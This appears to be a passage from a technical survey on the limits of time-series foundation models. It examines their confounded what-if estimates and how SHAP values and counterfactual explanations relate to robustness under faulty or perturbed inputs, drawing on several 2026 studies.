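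B is invented, but forecasting models in actual use may have the same fault. Many accept planned future values of a covariate, such as next month's prices. A planner can run the model on two price plans and take the difference between the forecasts as the effect of switching plans. Several studies from 2026 test whether that estimate is correct.

### A shop that discounts when demand is high

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four time series foundation models: Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex-2, and TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of the tabular model TabPFN. Bai preregistered the study, which means fixing the tests and the criteria for judging them before running any of the models. The main test data come from three linked series:

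Z_t = 0.6·Z_{t−1} + noise

X_t = 0.5·X_{t−1} + α·Z_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = 0.5·Y_{t−1} + β·X_t + γ·Z_{t−1} + noise

In a toy shop, Z could be the underlying demand, X the size of the discount and Y the sales. The true effect of the discount on the same day's sales is β, which Bai usually set to 1. α measures how strongly the shop adjusts its discounts to demand, and γ measures how strongly demand raises sales. Z is a confounder if both α and γ are above zero.

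Setting α to 0 produces randomized data, in which discounts don't depend on demand, as in an experiment. Bai gave each model 512 steps of either observational or randomized history and generated two forecasts, one with the future path of X raised by one standard deviation. The model's estimate of the effect is the difference between the two forecasts at the first step, divided by the size of the increase. The confounding gap is the average estimate from observational history minus the average estimate from randomized history.

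The gap is zero for a model that correctly estimates the true effect, but also for one that ignores X, as TimesFM-2.5 does without its optional covariate layer. Bai therefore also checks how strongly each model responds to X.

### Regression as a yardstick

Bai proves that even a perfect forecaster, if trained only on observational data, will generally mix the effect of X with X's association with the confounder Z unless its inputs account for Z. To find out how much confounding is normal, Bai derives the gap that ordinary least-squares regression would have.

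Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, and the model is given past demand but not future demand. With a long history, regression estimates the coefficients correctly, but to forecast it also needs a value for the missing demand. Bai's version of the regression estimates that value from X. In these data, Z is on average 0.43 units higher for each extra unit of X, so raising the planned discount by 1 raises the forecast by 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. With randomized history, X does not help predict Z and the forecast rises by 1, so the gap is 0.43. If the analyst also supplies future demand and keeps it the same in both forecasts, the regression's gap is zero.

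The first two columns of results below give each model's gap as a multiple of the regression's gap, fitted across different strengths of confounding. The third shows how much of the gap remained after Bai supplied the confounder's future values. The last comes from a separate test with β set to 0, so that X had no effect on Y.

| Model | Confounder hidden | Only its past supplied | Gap left when its future is supplied | Estimated effect when the true effect is 0 |
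| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.48 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | – | 89% | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariate layer | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 0.72 |

In the immediate response, TabPFN-TS was as confounded as regression, and the other three models were more so. Those three seem to report the long-run association between X and Y in the first step. Yesterday's sales carry over into today's, and a regression that leaves them out adds part of that carry-over to the effect of X. Bai found that such a regression predicted the three models' gaps more closely. Over the whole 64-step horizon, with the confounder hidden, none of the four models was more confounded than regression.

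In the test with no true effect, TabPFN-TS's estimate of 0.44 is the most serious error, because Bai had supplied the confounder's future values and regression would have given 0. The other three models had only the confounder's past values, and regression would have given 0.42 in that case. When the history was randomized, all four models correctly estimated an effect of about 0.

Bai had not expected multiples above 1.4, so they fell outside the preregistered categories and are officially "unclassified". Bai also replaced the planned effect measure before seeing any of these results, because under the original measure the regression used as a check didn't match the theory. Neither issue casts much doubt on the finding. A longer history did not remove the problem either. When Chronos-2 was given four times as much history, with only the confounder's past values supplied, its gap under the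 stronger levels of confounding fell from 0.98 to 0.85.

### Information that the models don't use

Observational data often can't reveal the effect, which could be a reason not to expect a correct answer from these models. Bai tested this with pairs of artificial worlds that look the same when only X and Y are observed. In one world, each unit of X or Z adds 1 to Y. In the other, X adds nothing and each unit of Z adds 3. In both, Y is on average 1.5 higher for each extra unit of X.

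Without future values of Z, no method could tell these worlds apart, and regression recovered almost none of the difference between the two effects. With those values, regression recovered 100% of the difference, Chronos-2 75% and TiRex-2 34%. The shortfalls of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 under these conditions are therefore due to the models themselves.

They also fail in different ways. Chronos-2 partly adjusts for an observed confounder, while TiRex-2 gives it too much weight. With future values of Z as input, TiRex-2's estimate from randomized history fell from 0.97 to 0.63, when it should have stayed near 1.

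Supplying only the past values of the confounder Z reduced Chronos-2's average gap only slightly, from 0.77 with Z hidden to 0.73. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports a similar failure. Chronos-2 forecasts a random walk almost perfectly when a covariate supplies the walk's values for the forecast period. But when a covariate runs ahead of the walk, so that its recorded past already contains those values, the model fails to use them.

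A model that uses covariates well does not necessarily adjust properly. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026, *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*) built a target series from three others by an exact formula and supplied all three as covariates. With eight weeks of hourly history, TabPFN-TS's error fell from 0.24 to less than 0.001, while Chronos-2's stayed at about 0.19. Yet in Bai's test, TabPFN-TS adjusted less than Chronos-2.

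Bai then looked for the missing information inside two of the models, using linear probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal values. On Chronos-2, one probe distinguished randomized from observational history 96% of the time, and others explained 71% to 80% of the variation in the true effect. The results for TiRex-2 were similar, so both models hold information that their forecasts fail to use properly. The probe results don't show that the networks had calculated the effect, because simple regression statistics from the same histories did even better. Bai concludes that Chronos-2 preserves the information rather than working out the answer.

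### Weak and distorted responses in physical systems

Won (2026) tested forecasting models on simulated engineering systems, such as a weight on a spring pushed back and forth by a varying force, in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*. Each model received a history of forces and positions, then forecast what would happen under two different future forces. Because Won simulated the systems, the true difference between the two outcomes was known. An error of 0 means the model predicted that difference exactly, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no difference.

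TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors of about 1 on every simulated system. By default, both relate each forecast step almost entirely to the covariate's value at that same step, so they can't represent a covariate whose effect builds up over time. A faithful explanation of TimesFM-2.5 would give no credit to the planned force at earlier steps, even though those earlier forces affect the spring's later motion.

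Chronos-2 responds to earlier inputs, but its predicted effects were only 33% to 80% of the true size and had the wrong shape. On the simplest oscillator, its error was still 0.57 after 8,192 steps of history, while a classical regression on past forces and positions reached 0.02 with 256 steps. Chronos-2's error on this system fell from 0.73 to 0.37 as noise added to the recorded positions rose to 30% of the signal's standard deviation. Won could not identify what inside the model caused this.

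Won's weak responses are compatible with Bai's excessive ones because the forces in Won's histories were random, which makes those histories resemble Bai's randomized ones. In Bai's study, Chronos-2's estimates from randomized history were also too low, averaging 0.81 to 0.97 of the true effect. The same model can therefore respond too weakly when its history comes from an experiment and too strongly when the history is confounded. The two errors can offset each other, so a response of about the right size doesn't show that the model has found the effect.

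Bai's own physical tests used a wind tunnel and a light tunnel whose controls had been varied at random. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 33% to 47% of the true effect of the intake fan on air pressure, and TiRex-2 predicted 18% to 22%. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 56% to 84% of the effect of a red light on a colour sensor. Within short windows the controls sometimes moved together by chance, which should have misled an associational model, but the responses hardly changed. Bai attributes this to insensitivity to the covariate rather than successful adjustment. The strong confounding in the synthetic data therefore did not appear on real equipment, where the main fault was that the models responded too weakly.

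### Accurate forecasts and wrong price effects

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, used a supermarket chain's records to compare models' forecast accuracy with their predicted price effects. The true effects are unknown, so they checked only whether each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise. For snack crackers, Chronos-2 made the most accurate forecasts but predicted lower sales in only 83% of cases. For breakfast cereals, it was the least accurate of the six methods but predicted lower sales in 94% of cases.

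Double machine learning, an econometric method, forecast less accurately than the best models but got the direction of the price effect right every time. It uses instruments, which are variables that affect sales only by shifting the price. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the method pools the price effect across products, so it will tend to get the direction right in almost every case or almost none.

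Hong and colleagues also used simulated sales data with known effects. Giving TabPFN the instruments as ordinary extra inputs improved its forecasts but raised its error on the price effect from 0.094 to 0.193. Choosing between the two versions by forecast accuracy would therefore have led to a worse estimate of the price effect.

Chronos-2's error on the price effect was slightly lower with confounded prices (0.083) than with unconfounded ones (0.097), which doesn't fit Bai's account. This may be because confounding exaggerated the price effect in these data, which partly offset the model's usual weak response.

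In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) found a similar mismatch in a simulated building in Chicago. A simple physical model fitted to ordinary records predicted the indoor temperature slightly better than Wang's own model, with an error of 0.76 °C against 0.82 °C. But its error in predicting the effect of a thermostat change was nearly twice that of Wang's model, at 1.36 °C against 0.75 °C. In Won's systems, by contrast, models with better forecasts nearly always gave better what-if answers. The random force drove most of the movement in those systems, so a model could not forecast well without learning how the system responded to it.

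Forecasts can get worse when covariates take unfamiliar values, even without confounding. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) built 37,665 tasks on simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks, and set the covariates themselves. They measured how much each model reduced error compared with repeating the last value. The reductions ranged from 48% to 85% when future covariates repeated values from the history, and from −7% to 50% when covariates went beyond the historical range. The reduction for TimesFM-3, a successor to TimesFM-2.5, fell from about 75% to about 42%. A counterfactual search is not inherently restricted to the recorded range, so it can easily end up where a model's what-if answers are least reliable.

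### Changing the process behind the series

Jander and colleagues object to editing observed values, and the two-lag series illustrates why. Raising its autocorrelation from 0.9 to 0.95 would change nearly every value in its history, which no edit to lag 1 or lag 2 can represent.

They therefore change one parameter of the program that generates the series, keep the random noise the same, and measure how the pattern changes in both the history and the forecast. They test Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 this way on six kinds of pattern, using 200 steps of history, 200 steps of forecast and 50 sets of random noise.

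Both models reproduced the wavelength of a regular wave at every length tested, from 5 to 100 steps. When a trend reversed at fixed intervals, TimesFM-2.5 began to fail with reversals 25 steps apart and Chronos-2 with reversals 50 steps apart. In a series that builds up to a threshold and then drops to zero, Chronos-2 kept the pattern, but TimesFM-2.5 smoothed it out at higher thresholds. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that longer intervals also leave fewer reversals in the history, so they can't tell whether the length of the intervals or the number of reversals caused the failures.

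They also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, because the forecasts looked more strongly autocorrelated than the histories. This conclusion is less certain, because a good point forecast leaves out unpredictable noise and so is usually smoother than the series. For the two-lag series, the best forecasts after today's value of 2 are 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and so on, which form a smooth curve even though the series itself is jagged. For pure noise, the best forecast is a flat line, and a tiny drift in that line would look like strong persistence.

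Their objection to edited values is strongest for lagged values. A shop can set next week's price, so changing that one number corresponds to a possible action. Their method also measures whether a forecast preserves a pattern, not whether the model correctly predicts the effect of a price cut.

### Retraining on randomized data

Bai tried to repair Chronos-2 in several ways. Including examples of randomized series alongside the history strengthened the model's response but didn't make it less confounded. Further training on 3,000 synthetic series in which X was randomized worked better. This training took a few minutes on a laptop and cut the gap by about 80%, but it raised the average forecasting error on a set of hourly series by 47%.

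Won had earlier found the same trade-off. After 26 minutes of training on simulated systems, Chronos-2's responses rose to between 83% and 96% of the true size, but its median error on ordinary hourly series rose from 0.69 to 0.89. Bai traced most of the average increase in error to forgetting. Mixing in artificial series like those in Chronos-2's original training, and adjusting only a small set of added weights, kept the increase to 1.4%. Over three runs, the model trained this way cut the gap by 52% when given the confounder's past values and by 61% when given its future values.

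That met Bai's preregistered target, although Bai found this version after trying many others against the same target. Even then, Chronos-2 did only about as well as regression. With observational history and a true effect of 1, its average estimate fell from 1.72 to 1.46, compared with 1.42 for regression. In the test with no true effect and the confounder's future supplied, its estimate got worse, rising from 0.16 to 0.23. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) instead trains new models from scratch on synthetic interventions, but its results are preliminary and the approach has not been validated on real series.

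### What SHAP and counterfactuals inherit

None of these what-if tests ran SHAP or a counterfactual search, so any implications for explanations are inferred. The inference is short because both methods change a model's inputs and record its forecasts, and the tests measured how forecasts respond to such changes. It applies most directly to counterfactual searches that change planned covariates, like the one for the food company's vacuum system.

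Suppose a planner wants Y to be 1 higher and asks for the smallest change in X that produces this forecast. If the model's response is proportional to the change, as the table assumes, the answer is 1 divided by the response per unit of X. The table uses Bai's averages for Chronos-2 with only the confounder's past supplied.

| History and model | True effect per unit of X | Model's response per unit | Suggested change in X | Real change in Y |
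| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observational, original model | 1 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Observational, retrained model | 1 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Randomized, original model | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Observational, original model | 0 | 0.47 | 2.13 | 0 |

Each suggestion is a valid counterfactual because the forecast would reach its target. But if the shop followed the suggestion in the first row, it would get little more than half the extra sales it planned for. In the last row, it would offer a large discount and gain no extra sales. SHAP values contain the same error. If the forecaster's response is linear, a discount one unit above average gets a marginal Shapley value of 1.72, which correctly describes the model but overstates the effect on sales by 72%. Causal Shapley values and recourse don't remove the error, because they also rely on the forecaster's response.

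In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS forecasts of electrical load in south-west Germany. When sunlight was weaker than the day before, SHAP attributed an increase in the forecast load to it. This makes sense because rooftop solar panels then supply less power. Hertel and colleagues take such agreement with expert knowledge as a sign that the models use covariates sensibly.

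The agreement supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Dull days also tend to be cooler, and people may switch on more lights then. The models had temperature as a separate input, but Bai's results suggest that Chronos-2 would adjust for it only partly. A grid operator therefore can't use these Shapley values to work out how much new solar panels would reduce the load, even if the values describe the model perfectly.

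A company may be unable to check a model's response using its own records. Bai tried such a check on a public dataset from an electricity transformer, where regression estimated an effect of −0.25 and Chronos-2 estimated +0.08. Confounding varied too little in the records to show which estimate was closer to the true effect, and Bai concludes that settling such a case requires an experiment or a test on synthetic data.

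## Why neither method shows how a model behaves under perturbed inputs

A forecaster's inputs can change by accident as well as by a planner's choice, for example when a sensor sticks or a day of records goes missing. Suppose the feed for lag 1 in the running example fails and delivers 0 instead of 2. The forecast from A, which outputs lag 1, drops from 2 to 0, and the forecast from B, which averages the two lags, drops from 1.75 to 0.75. If each value of the series is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, the expected next value is still 1.8, so A misses it by 1.8 and B by 1.05. B is the more robust model here because the fault reduces its accuracy less.

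Explanation stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input is perturbed, is separate from model robustness, although discussions of "robust explanations" often confuse the two. Widener and colleagues complain that SHAP captures a model's robustness poorly, but many of the experiments that seem to bear on this complaint measure explanation stability instead. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable whatever the model does, so stability alone doesn't show that the model is robust. Robustness alone doesn't make a model useful either, since a model that always predicts the average is perfectly robust.

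### A SHAP value is not a sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the forecast changes when an input changes slightly. In a linear model, an input at its mean has a marginal Shapley value of 0, whatever its coefficient. If lag 1 were at its mean of 0 today, its Shapley value would be 0 in both A and B, but a sensor error of 1 would still change A's forecast by 1 and B's by 0.5.

Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP for models with smooth outputs, illustrates the difference. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to changes in banks' forecasts between runs. The calculation moves all inputs in a straight line from their old values to their new ones, averages the forecast's sensitivity to each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the input. An input that stayed the same therefore gets zero, even if the forecast would have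 responded strongly to a change in it.

Forecaster F predicts x1 but adds 5 when x1 exceeds 2.1, perhaps because of a badly placed split in a decision tree. Lag 1 exceeds 2.1 about 1.8% of the time, so F's average forecast is 5 · 0.018, or 0.09. At x1 = 2 the forecast is 2, and the marginal Shapley value of lag 1 is 2 − 0.09 = 1.91. In forecaster A the value is 2, so the two explanations are almost the same. Yet raising lag 1 by 0.11 moves A's forecast from 2 to 2.11 and F's from 2 to 7.11. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would give lag 1 exactly 2 in both models, because the path ends just before the jump.

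A SHAP value can also be zero for an input the model is sensitive to. Suppose a version of model A adds 4 to its forecast whenever lag 1 is negative. Lag 1 is negative half the time, so the average forecast rises to 2. When lag 1 is 2, the forecast equals this average and lag 1 gets a SHAP value of 0, but a small change in lag 1 still changes the forecast by the same amount.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that examples like these exist for every attribution and every local behaviour. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

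- The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any attribution to an input, and any pattern of forecasts as that input varies within a small range around today's value, some model produces the two together. The proof changes the model only outside that range, just as the added 4 shifted the average without changing the nearby forecasts. It requires some background data outside the range and a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are.

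This shows that misleading models exist, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, which measure sensitivity at a single point, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The datasets included no forecasting tasks, and these methods would probably do better on a nearly linear forecaster, since they all recover the slope of a linear model.

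Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on perturbed inputs. For F, 11 forecasts are enough to find the jump, with lag 1 varied from 1.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. In an example with ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by over 1%. That figure already assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs do.

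### What the distance to a counterfactual measures

Counterfactuals give some of the information about robustness that SHAP values lack. Suppose an alarm goes off when the forecast reaches 7. From today's input, lag 1 would have to rise by just over 0.1 to set off the alarm under F, and by 5 under A. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is the size of the smallest input change that sets off the alarm, so no smaller error in the data can do so.

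This guarantee holds only if the search has found the nearest counterfactual, which ForecastCF, for example, does not ensure. A counterfactual at a distance of 0.3 shows that a disturbance of 0.3 is enough, but one of 0.1 might be too.

An attacker who wants to manipulate a forecast solves nearly the same problem as a counterfactual search. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose a false target, such as a reversed trend or a slow drift, and look for a change to the history that brings the forecast as close to it as possible. They limit how many past values may change and by how much. A counterfactual search instead looks for the smallest change that reaches the target. The two differ more in purpose than in mathematics, because an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed and an explanation has to make it visible.

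Counterfactual searches can accidentally produce adversarial attacks. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that counterfactuals for time-series classifiers often degenerate into imperceptible, rapid noise that flips the predicted class without meaningfully changing the series. The paper's remedy is to confine the changes to a few important stretches. This improves the explanation but discards evidence that the output flips under imperceptible noise, which someone checking for robustness needs to know.

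Even the exact nearest counterfactual applies to only one target and one input. If the target is a forecast of 1 or less, A and F both need lag 1 to fall by 1, so the counterfactual doesn't show F's jump. If lag 1 were 0 today, it would be 2.1 away from the jump instead of 0.1.

The nearest counterfactual also changes the inputs in the direction that moves the forecast most, but most faults don't follow that direction. Suppose independent noise with a standard deviation of σ affects each of n lags in a linear forecaster whose weights have length ‖w‖. The forecast then moves by about σ‖w‖, because most of the errors cancel out. The noise has a length of about σ√n, and a change of that length in the counterfactual's direction would move the forecast by σ√n · ‖w‖. That is √n times as far, or about 13 times for a week of hourly values (n = 168). Anyone who judged the effect of ordinary sensor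 noise by counterfactual distances would therefore greatly overestimate it.

The rules that keep counterfactuals plausible also exclude many real faults, so the more strictly a search applies them, the less it shows about how the model handles faulty inputs. For example, if the feed for lag 1 fails and reads 0 while lag 2 is 1.5, the reading is 3.1 standard deviations below its expected value of 1.35. A search with a limit of 3 standard deviations would never return it. Ates and colleagues use only series from real supercomputer runs because the processors' physical limits bound how far and how fast the measurements can move, but a broken sensor can report values beyond any such limit.

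### How forecasters cope with faulty data

The direct way to learn how a forecaster behaves under disturbance is to disturb its inputs and measure the errors, which is also the basis of the ratings that Lakkaraju and colleagues propose. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, did this in June 2026 with 21 models on six datasets of energy and weather records. Each model forecast 96 steps from 336 past steps, once from the clean history and once from a copy with one of four faults:

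1. A brief shock, such as a spike, which a buffering error also shifts or stretches in time.
2. A broken dependency, in which series that normally move together respond to a shock with the wrong timing, strength or sign.
3. A change of regime with gaps, in which the trend, seasonal pattern and volatility change partway through the history and blocks of values go missing around the change.
4. A cascade, in which a sensor drifts or sticks, its error spreads to other series after a delay, and those series then lose values.

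Zhao and colleagues call the shock and the broken dependency observation-level faults, because the process behind the series stays intact, and they call the regime change and the cascade mechanism-level faults. They placed each fault where it would matter most, using a score that includes how far a reference model's forecast moves when a stretch of history is hidden. This measure of importance helped them decide where to test, but they still needed the test to see how a model behaves under the fault.

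The table shows the median rise in squared error for seven of the 21 models. GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and iTransformer is a Transformer that treats each series as a unit.

| Model | Squared error on clean data | Shock | Broken dependency | Regime change with gaps | Cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |
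| iTransformer | 0.529 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 3% | 0% | 69,000% | 5,800% |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |

Under observation-level faults, no model's median error rose by more than 18%, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Under mechanism-level faults, a model's rank on clean data barely predicted its rank on faulty data, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.06. All 884 cases in which the error rose at least tenfold came from these two kinds of fault.

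Models that were more accurate on clean data also tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54 across all 21 models. iTransformer ranked third in accuracy and last in robustness, and TimesFM ranked second in accuracy and eighteenth in robustness. But N-BEATS, the most accurate model, ranked seventh in robustness.

Part of that negative correlation arises because robustness is measured as a percentage rise in error, and the same absolute rise is a larger percentage for a model with a small error to begin with. The faults raised the average squared error by about the same amount for N-BEATS (21) and FEDformer (23), a less accurate Transformer, but N-BEATS ended at 55 times its clean level and FEDformer at only 23 times. N-BEATS still had the fourth-lowest error on faulty data, so accuracy and robustness can go together to some extent. The three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos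 and Moirai, did poorly on both measures, because their absolute errors also rose the most.

The size of the faults also matters. The error of a forecaster that repeats the last recorded value can rise by 27,400% only if that value is badly wrong. On a clean error of 1.238, this is a rise of about 340. If the series are standardised, as the clean errors suggest, the last value was typically off by roughly 18 standard deviations. A simple range check might catch many such faults before they reached a forecaster.

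Disturbances designed to mislead a model do damage at much smaller sizes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested six foundation models on eight datasets and found most of them vulnerable. TimesFM's errors reached about 50 times their normal level. Changes near the end of the history did the most harm. Longer histories made forecasts from unaltered data more accurate but also made attacks more damaging. The strongest attacks could shift every past value by as much as the variance of the series, which is one standard deviation for a standardised series, so the changes were not always tiny.

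TimesFM did badly in both studies, but Chronos did badly in only one. Under attacks that could only query the model, Chronos's error, averaged over attack strengths, roughly doubled at most, whereas the regime changes in TS-Fault multiplied it by several hundred. The two studies may have used different versions of Chronos. Even so, a model's resistance to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence about its resistance to another.

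In October 2026, Zhao, Xu and Xue, three of the researchers behind TS-Fault, argued in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that forecasting benchmarks in general should adopt this kind of testing. They object that random noise, random gaps and small adversarial changes cannot represent faults that unfold over time, spread between series or coincide with missing data. They want each test to have a specified fault and severity, so that an operator can see the conditions under which a model fails. They add that foundation models may have been trained on public test data, but can't have been trained on a newly generated fault.

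Their main examples are Winter Storm Uri and the COVID-19 lockdowns. Uri hit Texas in February 2021 with record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages. During the lockdowns, the errors of electricity demand models grew to several times their usual size. The lockdowns also illustrate a problem with TS-Fault, because demand really did change and a good model would have followed it. TS-Fault alters the history but scores every forecast against the original future. It would therefore give a perfect robustness score to a model that ignored its inputs, and it counts a model that follows a new trend as fragile.

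In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) test whether a forecast changes when it should. They strengthen one feature of a real series, such as its trend, in both the history and the future, then compare the change in the forecast with the change in the true values. As in Won's tests, a score of 0 means an exact match and a score of 1 is as bad as no response. If the true values rise by 3 and the forecast by 2, the score is 0.33. On real series with a particular structure, models chosen with the help of these tests outperformed models chosen from an overall leaderboard. A buyer needs both kinds of test, because a forecasting model should ignore a broken sensor but follow a real change in demand.

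### How much the explanations move

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, distinguish four cases where an explanation should stay much the same: a little noise in the inputs, a redundant extra input, a small update to the model, and a gradual shift in the data. These distinctions are more useful than the paper's measurements, which include results for a model of Norwegian electricity load. The method they favour gets a perfect score by construction, and one of the reported distances between explanations is negative, which is impossible.

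*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that input rankings can be stable under noise yet change when the network is retrained. The team trained an LSTM on NASA's standard turbofan dataset to predict how many cycles an aircraft engine has left. They ranked its inputs by Integrated Gradients and by occlusion, which sets a few values to zero and records the change in the prediction. Adding noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal variation barely altered the rankings, with a correlation of 0.98 for both methods. Between two training runs of the same network, the correlations were only 0.63 and 0.56, the same refitting problem as with A and B. Nguyen and colleagues did not run SHAP because of the computation it requires.

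They also found that stability under noise is a poor guide to accuracy. Rankings from a Transformer's attention weights, which show how much the network draws on each time step, were just as stable, at 0.98. But zeroing the top-ranked 20% of inputs moved the prediction by only 13 cycles, compared with about 35 for the other two methods. The comparison is imperfect because the attention weights came from a different network.

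The evidence for SHAP itself comes from survival models. Anokhina and colleagues added noise to patients' records and compared marginal with conditional Shapley values. The conditional values were less stable on two of three datasets. The researchers suggest that the regressions used to fill in missing values add variation. On the third dataset, both were about equally unstable, perhaps because the model had overfitted and its predictions jumped when the inputs changed slightly.

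An unstable explanation may be the correct one when the forecast itself is unstable. When lag 1 rises from 2 to 2.11, its marginal Shapley value in forecaster F rises from 1.91 to 7.02, because the forecast has jumped by 5.11. A method that smoothed out this change would score better for stability but hide the model's worst fault. Scoring explanations for smoothness over time has a similar problem. The marginal Shapley value of lag 1 in forecaster A always equals lag 1, so the explanations are exactly as jagged as the series.

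SHAP values can also change when neither the input nor the model has changed. Kim and Park kept one sample from each of four datasets and changed only the background records that SHAP uses to fill in missing inputs. Over ten such changes, Kernel SHAP's attributions varied the most, while methods that treat each block of inputs as a single player were generally steadier. The test shows that the problem exists, but one sample per dataset is too few to show how common it is. This variation does not reflect the forecaster's behaviour, so an analyst can fairly treat it as a flaw in the explanation.

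Counterfactuals are fragile because the nearest one only just reaches the target forecast. The nearest history that brings B's forecast down to 1.0 is (1.25, 0.75). If each lag has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecast will be above 1.0 half the time. Aiming for 0.9 reduces this to about 8% of the time, but requires a 13% larger change to the history.

Tests of this kind are recent for time series, and Schlegel and Seidl still list the robustness of counterfactuals as a topic for future research. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) sets up one for four methods that explain classifiers, adding noise to both the original series and the counterfactual and checking whether the classifier still assigns the counterfactual to the intended class. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time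 Series Explanations* reports similar experiments. With noise in half the time steps, its new method's counterfactuals remained valid more than 80% of the time on two datasets. The classifier had been less confident in assigning a rival method's counterfactuals to the intended class, and these failed much more often, as the example of B would suggest.

Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could keep SHAP from revealing a classifier's bias by having the classifier detect the artificial inputs that SHAP generates and apply a harmless rule to them. Forecaster C's fault filter responds to the same kind of input, though it wasn't built to deceive. In 2021 Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals looked fair but changed drastically after a slight change to the input. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation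 for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) extends deliberate manipulation to time series by altering inputs to produce both a false label and an explanation the attacker chose. An auditor therefore can't treat a sensible-looking explanation as proof that nobody has tampered with the data.

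## Causal ratings as a supplement to explanations

Stress tests such as TS-Fault score a whole forecaster by its errors. As a related remedy, Widener and colleagues, who raised the four criticisms together, keep SHAP for explaining forecasts and also score the whole model by how its errors differ between conditions. Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava (2025) introduced this scoring method, called Rating-Driven Explanations, in *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)*.

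### How a rating works

A rating starts with a question about a model, such as whether a sensor fault makes its forecasts worse. The analyst then names three variables. The treatment T is the condition that changes, here the fault. The outcome O is usually the forecast error. The protected attribute Z is a grouping, such as the month or the company, that may also affect the error. The term "protected attribute" comes from work on fairness, where it refers to traits such as sex or age.

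In the causal graph, arrows run from T and Z to O. If Z also influences T, a third arrow runs from Z to T, and Z is a confounder. The Average Treatment Effect is

ATE = | E[ O | do(T = i) ] − E[ O | do(T = 0) ] |

where i is the condition being tested and 0 is the normal one. Suppose a fault sets lag 1 to 0 throughout the two-lag series, and the outcome is the squared error. Without the fault, the average squared error is 0.20 for forecaster A, which predicts the latest value, and 0.24 for forecaster B, which averages the last two. With the fault, it is 1.00 for A and 0.44 for B. The ATE is therefore 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B.

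Confounding matters when the analyst can't choose when faults occur. Suppose a fault always adds 1 to the error, and the error without a fault is 4 in winter and 1 in summer. If 80% of faulty days but only 20% of normal days fall in winter, the average error is 4.4 on faulty days and 1.6 on normal ones. The raw difference of 2.8 is nearly three times the true effect. The standard correction is to compare errors within each season and weight the seasons by how common they are:

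E[ O | do(T = i) ] = Σ E[ O | T = i, Z = z ] · P(Z = z), summed over the groups z

With equal numbers of faulty and normal days, each season has a weight of one half, and the formula gives 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. This adjustment works only if the graph is right. If faults also cluster on very hot days, which raise errors for other reasons, adjusting for season alone will remove only part of the bias.

The other main metric, the Weighted Rejection Score, has no treatment. It compares the errors of every pair of groups with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

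WRS = 1 · r₉₅ + 0.8 · r₇₅ + 0.6 · r₆₀

Here r₉₅ is the number of pairs that differ at the 95% confidence level, and the other two terms are the same count at 75% and 60%. A higher score means the errors differ between more groups, or with higher confidence.

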